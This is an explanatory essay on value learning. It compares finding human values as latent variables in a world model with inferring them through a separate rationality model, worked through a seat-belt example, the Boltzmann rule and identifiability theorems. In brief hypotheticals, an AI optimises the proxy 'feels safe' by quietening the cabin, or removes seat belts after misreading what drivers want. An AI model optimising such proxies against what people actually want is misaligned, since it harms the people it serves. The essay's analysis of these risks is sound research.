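# Should human values be latent variables in a world model or a separate interpretive layer?

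## What are the two designs?

Value learning is the part of AI alignment research that tries to get AI systems to use evidence about people to work out what they want, because nobody can list everything people want. Most of this evidence is behaviour, meaning what people do and say, and it never includes the wants themselves. For example, a camera can record a driver pulling away from the kerb but not how much the driver wants to arrive alive. Any such system therefore has to infer wants from what it observes, and researchers disagree about where in the system that inference belongs.

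In the single-model design, engineers train one predictive model of the world, including the people in it, and look for values among its hidden variables. In the separate-layer design, they train a model to predict human behaviour and use a separate model of human rationality to infer values from that behaviour.

### A driver without a seat belt

Some drivers often leave their seat belts off even though they do not want to die. NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026), a roadside survey by the federal road-safety agency, found that 91.3% of adult front-seat occupants in the United States wore belts. The share was 93.4% in heavy traffic and 84.4% in light traffic. Many of the rest wear a belt only on some trips. Virginia Tech's *If you think seatbelt use inconvenient, consider the inconvenience of being injured* (2013) found that occasional users buckled up on more than 80% of trips that involved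 an interstate highway, but on only about half of the trips that kept to secondary roads.

Suppose this driver wears a seat belt on 80% of interstate trips and 50% of back-road trips. Those two numbers are part of the driver's *policy*, the rule or set of probabilities by which an agent chooses actions in each situation. Even a full policy, which would cover every situation, would not include the driver's reasons for acting.

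A *reward function* gives each state or action a number to represent what an agent wants. This driver's might put a huge negative number on dying and a small negative one on the strap across the chest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define a *rationality model*, or planner, as a map from a reward function to a policy. The map includes all of the person's good sense, bias and forgetfulness, so two drivers who want the same things can behave differently if one of them forgets things on short trips.

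A *world model* predicts observations, usually through an internal account of what produces them. The term is used loosely. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) lists video predictors, and even the implicit predictive structure inside large policies, among the things called world models. *WorldFoundry* (2026) defines the term more narrowly, as a model that infers a hidden state from observations, simulates that state forward, and changes its forecast when someone acts differently. In the driver's case, such a model might infer from the time of day and the route that this is a quick errand, forecast a trip without a seat belt, and change that forecast if the car sounds a chime.

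Here, "quick errand" is a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity that the model infers from what it does observe. In a neural network such variables carry no labels, so researchers look for them with a *probe*, a small classifier or regression that they train on the network's internal activations to read out a chosen quantity. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (2023) compressed the lists of numbers that language models use to represent text to a few dimensions, then fitted a logistic model to test whether those dimensions still held enough information about human wellbeing to classify examples.

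### The single-model design

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, describes a version of this design in the essay *Alignment By Default*. It would work as follows for the driver.

1. Engineers train a model to predict, on road footage, repair bills, conversations, whatever they have. Nobody tells it that drivers have wants. But the same person who skips the belt also slows down on ice and pays for new brake pads, and one internal quantity that stands for "wants to stay alive" would help to predict all of this at once.
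2. Someone finds that quantity inside the trained model. It might be a single neuron, or a direction in the space of activations.
3. The AI acts on it. A planning component compares the futures that the model forecasts and picks the actions that score best on the quantity found in step 2.

Wentworth also considers having a second system, rather than a person, find the variable. This system would train on human feedback with access to the first model's internals, in the hope that it will learn to use the variable already there because that is the easiest way to score well.

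This design is attractive because nobody has to write a theory of human psychology. The difficulty lies in step 2 instead. Wentworth illustrates it with a simulation that tracks every molecule in a person's body. The simulation would predict each reach for the buckle perfectly, and it would contain the driver's values in the same sense that the driver's body does, but an engineer would not know which part of it to use as a target. A *pointer* is whatever specifies that part for the system. Wentworth hopes that ordinary networks, which lack the capacity to track molecules, will form compact variables for human values, as some already do for trees.

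### The separate-layer design

Here the designers commit themselves in advance to an account of how wants produce choices.

1. A model learns to predict the driver's choices, which amounts to learning the policy.
2. The designers supply a rationality model, or at least a family of them with a few adjustable settings.
3. An algorithm solves for the wants. It searches for a reward function that, fed through the rationality model, gives back the policy from step 1.
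4. The AI acts on that reward function using its own planning ability, without the driver's lapses.

Researchers call steps 1 to 3 *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). Step 4 is the reason for doing them. An AI that only imitated the driver would leave the belt off on half of all back-road trips. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a reward function is more useful than a copied policy when a system has to outperform people or work in new environments.

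The values inferred in step 3 depend heavily on the rationality model, as some arithmetic on seat belts shows. *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, a manuscript from the late 1970s by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, puts the risk at about one death in 3.5 million trips. According to NHTSA, belts cut the risk of fatal injury to front-seat car occupants by 45%. Together, these figures imply that a belt prevents roughly one death in eight million trips. If we assume that a driver is perfectly rational and that buckling up is ten cents' worth of bother to them, then from an unbuckled belt we would infer in step 3 that they value their own life at less than $800,000.

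Economists do make this kind of inference. *Automobile Seatbelt Usage and the Value of Statistical Life* (Hakes and Viscusi, 2007) used Americans' seatbelt use to estimate the value of a statistical life at $1.9 million to $8.4 million, which was not statistically different from the values people gave in surveys. So assuming that people are rational can give sensible answers across a population, but the assumption is much less convincing for an individual who doesn't wear a seatbelt.

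Slovic and colleagues explained that individual differently. People place an extremely high value on their lives, but they have limited attention, ignore hazards whose probability is close to zero, and think about one trip at a time. Over a lifetime of 40,000 trips, the chance of dying is about 1%. When the researchers showed people the lifetime figures, 39% expected to wear a belt more often. Of the 41 people who saw single-trip figures, only four expected any change. Under this kind of rationality model, an unbelted trip is hardly any evidence about how much the driver wants to live.

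Both accounts fit the same trips, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that such accounts cannot be told apart from behaviour alone. People's own explanations don't always settle the question either. In NHTSA's *Psychological Constructs Related to Belt Use* (2020), the most common reasons for not wearing a belt were a short drive, forgetting, and discomfort. Discomfort looks like a preference and forgetting looks like an error, but skipping the belt because the drive is short could be either.

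Charlie Steiner, the alignment researcher whose writing the seat-belt example comes from, describes a crude form of the separate layer in *the artificial intentional stance*. Designers train the best world model available, then add rules that treat one object in the model as an agent with desires. Steiner thinks this fails, partly because "eat" and "strawberry" are human-level concepts just as much as "want" is.

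Strictly speaking, the driver's wants are a latent variable in both designs. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* uses the term for the separate-layer case, in which a value function is inferred from watching an expert driver. The designs differ in how the link between wants and behavior is set. In the separate-layer design, people write the link down, or at least limit its form, and the variable called "reward" has its role from the start. In the single-model design, the link is learned in training, and people must work out afterwards which variable, if any, plays that role.

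### The Boltzmann choice rule

The commonest rationality model in this field is a single line of mathematics, which takes its name from the Boltzmann distribution in physics. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × its value), or in full:

P(a) = exp(β·V(a)) / Σ exp(β·V(a′))

where V(a) is the value of action a to the person and the sum runs over all the available actions. When an action has consequences further on, V is the total reward that the person can expect from taking it now and acting optimally afterwards.

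The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, call it a coefficient for how rational the human is. At β = 0, the person is equally likely to choose any option. As β approaches infinity, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. In between, the person makes mistakes, but fewer when the options differ more in value.

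With two options, the rule is easy to invert. The odds of buckling up equal exp(β × the gap in value between belt and no belt). On interstates the driver's odds are four to one, so β times the gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. On back roads the odds are even, so the gap is zero and the rule implies that the driver is indifferent. The data determine only the product of β and the gap. A gap of 1.39 with β = 1 predicts the same behaviour as a gap of 0.139 with β = 10. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β therefore requires a calibration case in which the reward is already known.

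Jeon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to infer the reward function. The probability of a reward function given a choice is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the choice under that function. Suppose there are two equally likely candidates, one in which the driver prefers wearing the belt by one unit of value and one in which the driver prefers going without by one unit. After observing four trips, three of them unbelted, the system assigns an 88% probability to the driver preferring no belt if β is 1, and 99.8% if β is 3. If the driver was in fact distracted on the unbelted trips, the higher β has led the system to treat distraction as a near-certain preference. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports more generally that overestimating β does particular harm to what a system infers.

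The rule applies to chatbots as well as to robots and drivers. Its two-option version, the Bradley–Terry model, links a person's choice between two chatbot answers to a score for each answer. Developers use it to train *reward models*, networks that learn from human judgements to score an AI's outputs.

Its weakness is that it treats human error as random noise. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people depart from the optimum in systematic ways. For example, a driver who rounds tiny risks down to zero underestimates the danger on every trip.

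### Latent in the AI, latent in the driver

The driver has a world model too. Nobody sees danger on a road directly, so the driver infers it from speed, traffic and memory. Danger is a latent variable in the driver's world model, while the driver's wants are a latent variable in the AI's. Writers on this subject use the same word for both, which can cause confusion.

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that human values, like the driver's, are mostly about variables people infer. People care about other people, trees and cars, and hardly at all about the raw light reaching their eyes. They also care about the things themselves, not their own estimates of them. The driver wants to be alive at the end of the trip, which is different from feeling safe during it. Yet the model of the world in which those values make sense can be wrong. Wentworth's extreme example is a person who values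 the happiness of ghosts. The driver's error is milder, perhaps a belief that nothing ever happens on the back road. Sharon Berlin, who worked on the Virginia Tech research, suggested that occasional seat belt users may have an unrealistic view of the risk of certain trips.

A good predictive model of this driver would probably contain several related variables: the actual risk on the road, the risk as the driver sees it, how safe the driver feels, and how much the driver wants to survive. These are often correlated. An AI that optimized for "feels safe" could do very well by making the cabin quieter, without reducing the actual risk.

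### Where the designs come apart

Such a mistake may go unnoticed on ordinary roads. Either design can predict the driver's next trip well, and an assistant that only has to sound a chime at the right moment needs little more than that. The mistake matters when an AI acts in situations that no driver has faced, such as designing the cars. A system that has inferred that the driver dislikes seat belts will remove them, while one that has inferred that the driver wants to live but forgets to buckle up will build a belt that fastens itself, even though both inferences are compatible with every trip in the data.

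Steinhardt points out that a model can predict well in the settings it has seen while assigning the wrong values to its latent variables, and then fail in very different settings. More data of the same kind may not help. Some preferences also never show up in the data, because people care about much more than they can demonstrate through their actions, as de Font-Reaulx observes in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. The driver, for example, has never had the chance to choose between two cities laid out by a machine, so an AI that lays out cities would have to infer that preference from things like trips to the shops.

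## Can behaviour alone reveal what a person values?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, imagines having unlimited computing power and a table that lists what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to use these to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem" because a real system would also have to cope with incomplete data and limited computing power. He considers it wide open, and thinks it would be hard even for a simulated person making simple decisions in a toy universe.

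The table already predicts the person perfectly, so machine learning's usual method of making predictions more accurate cannot improve it. To do better than a copy of the person, an AI needs to know which entries record the person's mistakes. This is why Christiano calls the model of human error "the main affair". Engineers usually settle for modelling error as random noise, as in the Boltzmann rule. Christiano doubts that an accurate account of how people fall short of their goals would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. Cognitive science may not help either. If there is a principled answer to what the brain is optimising, it is probably something like reproductive success rather than what the person values.

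Simple error models work on narrow tasks. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published real-world use of IRL. Engineers fitted a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. People choosing a route know roughly what they want and mostly manage to get it. Christiano expects the same approach to fail for designing a city, running a company or setting policy.

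### Any reward function fits

Armstrong and Mindermann formalised this worry as a theorem. In their setting, the person's policy assigns a single action to each state, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. The AI knows the policy perfectly, so it can learn nothing more by observing the person. It has to find a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) is the person's policy. Any such pair is called *compatible* with the policy.

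"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof defines the planner as the function that outputs this policy whatever reward function it is given. So a driver who never wears a seat belt might want to live, want to die, or want something unrelated to driving, and for each of these there is a planner that leads to exactly the same behaviour.

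One might hope that the AI could hedge, by choosing actions that are passable under every reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out with a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents with a corrupted reward signal. The *regret* of a policy is the reward that an agent misses by following it instead of the best policy. Whatever policy π the AI follows,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over R and π′ of Reg(π′, R)

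In words, there is always some reward function under which the AI does at least half as badly as it is possible to do.

The person's behaviour cannot rule out that the AI's policy has at least half the largest possible regret. Let M be the largest possible regret, and let R be a reward function that produces it, so that M is the difference in reward between the best and worst policies under R. If the AI's policy falls short of the best by x, it beats the worst by M − x. Reversing the sign of R makes the worst policy the best, so the AI's policy now falls short of the best by M − x. Either x or M − x is at least half of M, and the person's behaviour is compatible with both R and its reverse.

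### Three simple, absurd explanations

A planner that ignores what goes into it looks like a cheat. Scientists have a standard remedy for cheats of this kind, which is to prefer the simplest theory that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Three compatible pairs do very well on this measure:

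- The indifferent pair. The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner outputs the policy regardless. The driver wants nothing and just does things.
- The greedy pair. The reward is 1 for whatever action the policy picks and 0 for all others, and the planner takes the highest immediate reward. The driver wants to do exactly what they do, and so never makes a mistake.
- The anti-greedy pair. This is the greedy pair with both signs reversed. The driver hates every action they take and always picks the worst one available.

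One short instruction ("apply the planner to the reward function") recovers the policy from any compatible pair, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the policy. Adding a few instructions to the policy produces any of the three absurd pairs. So all three are simple, with lengths within a small constant of the minimum.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible pair is longer than the absurd ones, and they argue for this informally. A sensible pair has to specify how far the person falls short in every situation. Take anchoring, the bias by which irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, change what people will pay for goods. A full account would have to include why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it is in this particular buyer. The absurd pairs contain no such detail, because nobody ever errs in the indifferent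 and greedy pairs, and everybody errs by the same amount at every step in the anti-greedy pair.

Observers also disagree about what counts as an error. In a 1984 study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, from 1974, people disagreed about what was rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued with them. A pair that matches one observer's judgement therefore reflects the observer as well as the person.

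This part of the case is weaker than the proof. It gives good reason to think that a sensible pair is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too. The shortest program that reproduces that behaviour might happen to compute it from the person's real wants and biases, in which case the sensible pair would also be close to the minimum complexity.

Even a preference for simpler explanations would not rule out one that reverses the person's values. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p does with its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. The reversed pair adds only two minus signs and predicts identical behaviour, but it attributes to the person the opposite of what they want. For example, the same behaviour fits a driver who wants to live but forgets the seat belt on short trips and a driver who wants to die but mistakenly wears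 it on longer ones.

### Does the setup rig the result?

Whether program lengths are "within a small constant" of each other depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair is the single symbol 0 and every other pair is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to "c-reasonable" languages, in which building the absurd pairs or reversing the signs adds at most c bits. They acknowledge that what makes a language reasonable is an open problem.

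The constant can matter a lot. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a theory's probability, so a pair that is ten bits longer than another starts out about a thousand times less likely. A language in which minus signs take many bits to write could make the true pair much more likely than the reversed one. But somebody would have to choose that language, and the person's behaviour gives no reason to choose it over one that favours the reversed pair by the same margin.

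Counting running time as well as program length does not help much. The greedy pair seems slow because its planner has to run the whole policy once for each available action to find which one earns the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this with a planner that reads the reward function's source code, identifies the policy inside it, and runs that policy once. The indifferent pair does not have this problem. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex is not enough either, since one could use the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest.

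*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay that builds on the theorem, compares general relativity with a rival theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as Einstein's equations require. No observation could favour one theory over the other, and an engineer could use either, so the choice makes no practical difference. Two accounts of someone's preferences can also fit the same behaviour equally well, but an AI that maximises one may produce a very different world from an AI that maximises the other. A commenter on the essay gives the example of a person who drinks coffee every day and has never touched heroin. Under one model of human error, drinking the coffee is a mistake, while under another the mistake is abstaining from heroin, because people who try it go on to behave as if they want it.

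### The driver who goes unbelted on 70% of trips

The Boltzmann rule makes all this easy to work through. Take a driver more careless than most, who leaves the belt off on 70% of trips. The odds are 0.7 to 0.3, and the natural logarithm of the odds is 0.85. Suppose we also allow for habit, meaning a pull towards the usual action that has nothing to do with its value. Then

β × (value of no belt − value of belt) + habit = 0.85

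and there are many ways to make the left side come out right.

| β | Habit | Value of no belt minus value of belt | Predicted unbelted trips | The driver on this account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +0.85 | 70% | Likes going without |
| −1 | 0 | −0.85 | 70% | Prefers the belt, but tends to choose what they like less |
| 1 | 2.85 | −2 | 70% | Prefers the belt, but habit wins |

The record of trips does not rule out a negative β, a simple case of the reversed pair, though it may seem contrived. Many drivers would explain their own trips by habit.

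Observing ten thousand more trips would fix the 70% to within about one percentage point, but all three accounts would still fit. Observing the driver in new conditions seems more promising, though each account can explain a change in behaviour too. Suppose that in heavy traffic the driver leaves the belt off only half the time, so that the log-odds fall to zero. With β = 1 and no habit, the driver no longer prefers to go without the belt. With β = −1, the driver no longer prefers to wear it, which is odd in heavier traffic but not impossible. On the habit account, the preference for the belt may have grown from 2 to 2.85, as one might expect of someone who wants to stay safe, or the habit may have weakened from 2.85 to 2.

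If we assume that β is 1 and that the habit is equally strong in all traffic, we learn that traffic raises the value of the belt by 0.85, but we still don't learn whether the driver wants to wear it on an ordinary day. We also didn't get the assumption about habit from the trips.

### Ambiguity under a known rationality model

Researchers who discuss ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) often mean a milder kind, which remains even when we know how a person's values produce their choices. If we knew that the driver follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 and has no habits, we could infer that the values of the two options differ by 0.85. We still couldn't determine each value, because adding the same constant to both leaves the driver's choices unchanged, but that constant doesn't affect anything that matters.

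The trouble returns once actions have consequences further on. Rawat and Rust review IRL alongside dynamic discrete choice, a branch of econometrics that took up the same problem in the 1980s. Both fields usually assume that people maximise expected reward over time. Write Q(s, a) for the total value of taking action a in state s, meaning the immediate reward plus the discounted value of everything that follows. With β = 1,

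log( π(a|s) / π(a′|s) ) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the person chooses a in state s. Behaviour therefore reveals differences between the Q values in each state, but not their levels. With 100 states and three actions, the policy supplies 200 independent numbers, and the reward function has 300. One number per state is missing.

Those missing numbers have a neat form. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward by

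r(s, a) + γ × (expected Φ of the next state) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the weight that the person puts on rewards one step later. This is *reward shaping*. It works like a deposit scheme, in which the driver collects a sum on entering a state and hands it back on leaving, so no route gains or loses overall. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), expert behaviour fixes the reward only up to shaping of this kind, however rich the data.

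One member of this family, which Rawat and Rust call the "trivial estimator", reveals almost nothing about what a person values. It sets the reward for each action equal to log π(a|s), the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. For the careless driver, this gives −0.36 for going unbelted and −1.20 for buckling up. These rewards fit the behaviour perfectly and satisfy every equation for optimal choice. They also make every future state worth exactly zero, so the driver cares about nothing beyond the present act. As with the greedy pair, the driver is rewarded for doing what the driver does.

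Shaped rewards give the same behaviour only while the world works as it did before. The expected value in the formula depends on how likely each action is to lead to each state, and if those probabilities change, the deposits and refunds no longer cancel. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment with a simulated four-legged robot. Its designers trained it with an imitation method that mixed up the reward with the way the robot's body moved, and when they disabled two legs, it failed completely. With a second method, which learned the shaping term separately and discarded it, the robot developed a new crawling gait. The guarantee behind that method holds only if the outcome of each action is certain and rewards depend only on the state.

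Economists often fill in the missing numbers by assuming the reward of one action in every state, for instance by setting the reward for quitting a serialised novel to zero. If this assumption is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong too, even though the model still fits the behaviour perfectly. Some forecasts about new circumstances are unaffected, because they are the same under every reward function that fits the behaviour.

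Richer data can also identify a person's reward function. Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that two environments are enough to identify it up to a constant, provided that actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. The same holds for two people who share a reward function but plan over different horizons, if the observer knows both discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where the observer doesn't know them. If the observer assumes the wrong discount factors, either no reward function fits or exactly one does, and that one may be false. Rawat and Rust cite this paper as showing that different horizons identify both the rewards and the discount factors, but Yao and colleagues claim less. They observed in practice that with more than two experts, only a small set of discount factors allows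 any reward function to fit, which is enough in many applications.

All of these methods assume that we know how the person turns rewards into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that the ambiguity they describe is different in kind, because observing the person in more tasks may not remove it. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose considering the whole "feasible set", meaning all the reward functions that are equally plausible given the feedback, and choosing whatever does best under the worst of them. This cautious approach is sensible when the set is small, but when the planner is unknown, the set contains every reward function, and the half-maximal regret bound applies to the cautious choice too.

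Rawat and Rust note that there is relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who are only boundedly rational, or on telling whether a poor choice comes from an inability to optimise or from false beliefs. In one of their examples, economists did recover beliefs, explaining professional tennis players' suboptimal serves by distorted beliefs about which serves win points. They could do this because they assumed that the players wanted to win, but someone trying to infer a person's reward can't assume it in advance.

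### An agent with a known goal

Even an observer who knows an agent's goal can't always predict what it will do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) asks how well an observer could predict an AI agent in a new environment from its behaviour in an old one. The paper makes several assumptions in the observer's favour: the agent maximises a known utility, the observer can record that utility, and the agent's world model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the old environment. However, the observer doesn't know what causal relationships the world model contains.

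In Bellot and colleagues' running example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how each affects patients' health and blood pressure. Some new patients also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. They construct two causal models that agree on everything the AI has seen. In one, treatment 1 works for 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, the figures are 40% and 80%. The AI could be using either model, so we cannot tell from its record which treatment it will choose.

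The paper's main results are bounds on the AI's "preference gap", which measures how much better it judges one decision to be than another, on a scale from −1 to 1. An observer can rule out a decision only if the possible gaps all fall on one side of zero. For the patients on the second drug, the advantage of treatment 1 could be anything from −0.4 to 0.8. The bounds widen to −0.55 and 1 for a group of older patients, 90% of whom have high blood pressure, compared with 40% in the original data. If the AI learns that something has changed but not how, the gap could take any value on that scale, so the observer cannot rule out any decision, whatever the past behaviour was.

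Bellot and colleagues also relax the assumption about the goal. Suppose the AI is pursuing its own notion of health, which agrees with the recorded measure at least 90% of the time when that measure is good. The range for patients on the second drug then widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's notion relates to the recorded measure, the bounds are −1 and 1, which makes them useless.

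The bounds tighten if the new conditions were already common in the old data, or if the observer has seen the agent in several environments, and in some cases they rule out a bad decision. But the results concern an agent that maximises a utility the observer can measure, at least through a correlated proxy. People do not maximise a utility, and we have no such measure for them.

### What could other data add?

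Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to both designs when behaviour is their only data. In the separate-layer design, the designers choose the planner, which largely determines the inferred reward. In the single-model design, training selects for accurate prediction, and a network can predict the careless driver equally well whether its internals resemble the liking account, the habit account or neither. A compact variable for "wants to stay alive" might still form, as Wentworth hopes, but good predictions are no evidence that it has.

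Looking inside a person might help distinguish values that produce the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who is playing poker against Bob, holds a full house, and decides to call. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she is probably winning. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, yet both lead her to call. Alice's algorithm would show which one she has. In one version, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above half. In the other, it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls if it is below half. But this method works only if the variables in the algorithm mean what their names suggest, and the neurons in a brain aren't labelled.

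Sometimes even a full program with clear labels does not reveal what an agent values. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an earlier and less formal version of the argument, describes an agent that presses button 0 until somebody else presses button X, then switches to button 1. The agent might want to press button 0, in which case X acts like coercive brain surgery. It might want to press button 1, in which case X releases it from an irksome social obligation. Or X might change which button the agent enjoys pressing.

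A commenter objected that a retractable pen also has a button that changes what it does, and nobody asks about a pen's values. That seems right about an agent this simple. The same commenter suggested that a reward function properly applies to an agent that predicts consequences and picks whichever scores best, as a chess program does. Brain data would be most informative if people worked somewhat like that. The essay's reply was that random considerations sway many human values, particularly little-examined ones, in much the way that button X sways the agent.

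Asking people what they want is easier than reading their brains, but a complete policy already includes everything they would say. All three accounts of the careless driver can be extended to predict the remark "I wish I had buckled up". The remark becomes evidence about the driver's wants once we assume that people are usually sincere and know what they want. Both assumptions are reasonable up to a point, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite survey research in which people's judgements of their own values changed with the order of the questions.

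People's judgements of one another may be the most useful addition to observed behaviour. A passenger who sees the driver set off without a belt will say that the driver forgot, and other passengers will often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so people who agree must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone, which the paper calls *normative assumptions*. An AI could learn to reproduce such judgements from examples. But the passenger's remark is itself only behaviour, so somebody has to tell the AI to treat it as information about the driver. Somebody also has to decide whose remarks count, because observers from different cultures can explain the same act differently.

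## How does a separate model of human rationality work?

Since behaviour alone fits any set of values, the separate-layer design has to add assumptions about how people get from what they value to what they do. Researchers usually express these assumptions as probabilities. They describe a range of possible people, each with certain values, beliefs and biases, and work out how likely each of them would be to act as the real person did. Bayes' rule then gives

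P(values, beliefs, biases | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | values, beliefs, biases) × P(values, beliefs, biases)

The first factor on the right is the rationality model. The second is the *prior*, which is how common the designers think each kind of person is before they observe anything. Adding up the results over all beliefs and biases gives a probability for each set of values.

Suppose that 90% of drivers want to wear a seat belt, 10% would rather not, and half of each group are forgetful. Drivers who would rather not wear the belt leave it off on 90% of trips. Drivers who want to wear it leave it off on 10% of trips, or on 60% if they are forgetful. If we see someone set off without a belt, the formula gives a 78% probability that they want to wear one. Without forgetfulness in the model, the probability would be 50%. The designers cannot learn all of these numbers from the driver's trips,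 so they have to get some of them elsewhere.

### Noisy rationality

The simplest rationality model to put into the formula is the Boltzmann rule, which makes inference possible by treating mistakes as random noise. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses it to model how people guess each other's goals. Inverse planning means using a model of how someone plans to infer their goal from their actions.

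Sixteen people watched a dot move through simple mazes with three marked goals. Each of the 99 clips paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely the dot was to be heading for each goal. Some mazes had a wall with a gap. When the dot went around the wall, viewers rated the goal it could have reached faster through the gap as less likely, as the Boltzmann rule predicts.

A model in which the dot had one fixed goal had a correlation of 0.82 with the viewers' average ratings. Allowing the goal to change raised this to 0.97. In the fixed-goal model, a change of direction could only be noise, so the model fitted best with a β of 0.5, compared with 2 for the changing-goal model. In a second experiment, viewers saw a whole path and judged what the dot had been aiming for earlier on. The correlations were 0.57 for the fixed-goal model and 0.95 for the changing-goal model.

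These numbers slightly overstate the evidence for the theory. A rule of thumb that picks whichever goal the dot last moved towards scored 0.96 in the first experiment, so most of the clips did little to distinguish inverse planning from a much cruder method. The useful clips were those in which the last move was ambiguous and viewers still took the earlier path into account. The experiments also measured agreement with people's guesses, which is easier to achieve than correctly inferring what a real person wants.

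### Named biases

Psychologists have described many systematic mistakes that people make, and designers can write these into the rationality model one by one. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to give too much weight to rewards that are available soon. A reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow feels like $55, so the person takes $100 today instead. But $110 in 31 days feels like $3.44 and $100 in 30 days feels like $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the $110, then switches to the $100 when day 30 arrives.

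A "naive" planner doesn't foresee this change, while a "sophisticated" one does. In Evans and colleagues' example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth has similar tastes but takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Alice's path is inefficient whichever place she prefers, because another branch of the doughnut shop is closer to where she started. If she is naive, though, we can infer a good deal about her preferences from her path. She must value the café more than the doughnuts, because she headed for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts when they were near.

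The system infers Alice's tastes, her beliefs about which shops are open, her impatience and her randomness together. This works only if the designers included the kinds of mistakes she makes in the model. Either a false belief or a bias could also explain the same path. For example, if there is a closed noodle shop along Beth's route, she might have been heading there without knowing it was closed.

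Evans and colleagues showed 50 people three trips by one character, who ate doughnuts twice and reached the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that the character preferred the café, and 54% of the people thought so too, with a margin of error of seven points. Both figures are close to 50%, so the match is only weak evidence for the model. They do differ from the result of a model without hyperbolic discounting, which infers that the character preferred doughnuts.

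Another of their experiments shows that people's explanations of a choice depend on what they already know about the person choosing. After seeing two trips that suggested the character liked the café, 120 people rated temptation as the best explanation for a path like Alice's. People who hadn't seen those trips wrote their own explanations, which mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation.

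A known bias can also reveal values that rational behaviour would hide. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole regardless of what the two available rewards are worth, so an observer cannot tell which reward they prefer. An over-optimistic person risks the hole to get the larger reward.

### Limited planning

People also make mistakes because planning is hard. Someone who leaves their keys inside and locks the door has not revealed a wish to be locked out. Tan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model a person who looks a few steps ahead, carries out that partial plan, and plans again when it runs out or something unexpected happens. The amount of looking ahead is random, and very short and very long searches are both unlikely. In simplified form, the observer computes

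P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × Σ P(actions | plan) × P(plan | goal)

where the sum runs over all the plans the person might have made. There are far too many to list, so the program keeps a limited set of guesses about the goal and the plan, extends them as new actions arrive, and drops the ones that fit badly. Inference is possible here because the goals come from a short list and the designers' planner is assumed to resemble the person's.

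In a pilot study, eight people watched ten paths through a maze with locked doors, single-use keys and three gems. Six of the paths included detours or failures. The model's guesses about which gem the agent wanted correlated with people's at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the noisy rationality model. Tan and colleagues also tested the model on puzzles that five people had solved, which is a better test because it has a right answer. Three-quarters of the way through a path, the model picked the correct gem 79% of the time. In a second puzzle, where people stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words, it was right 73% of the time.

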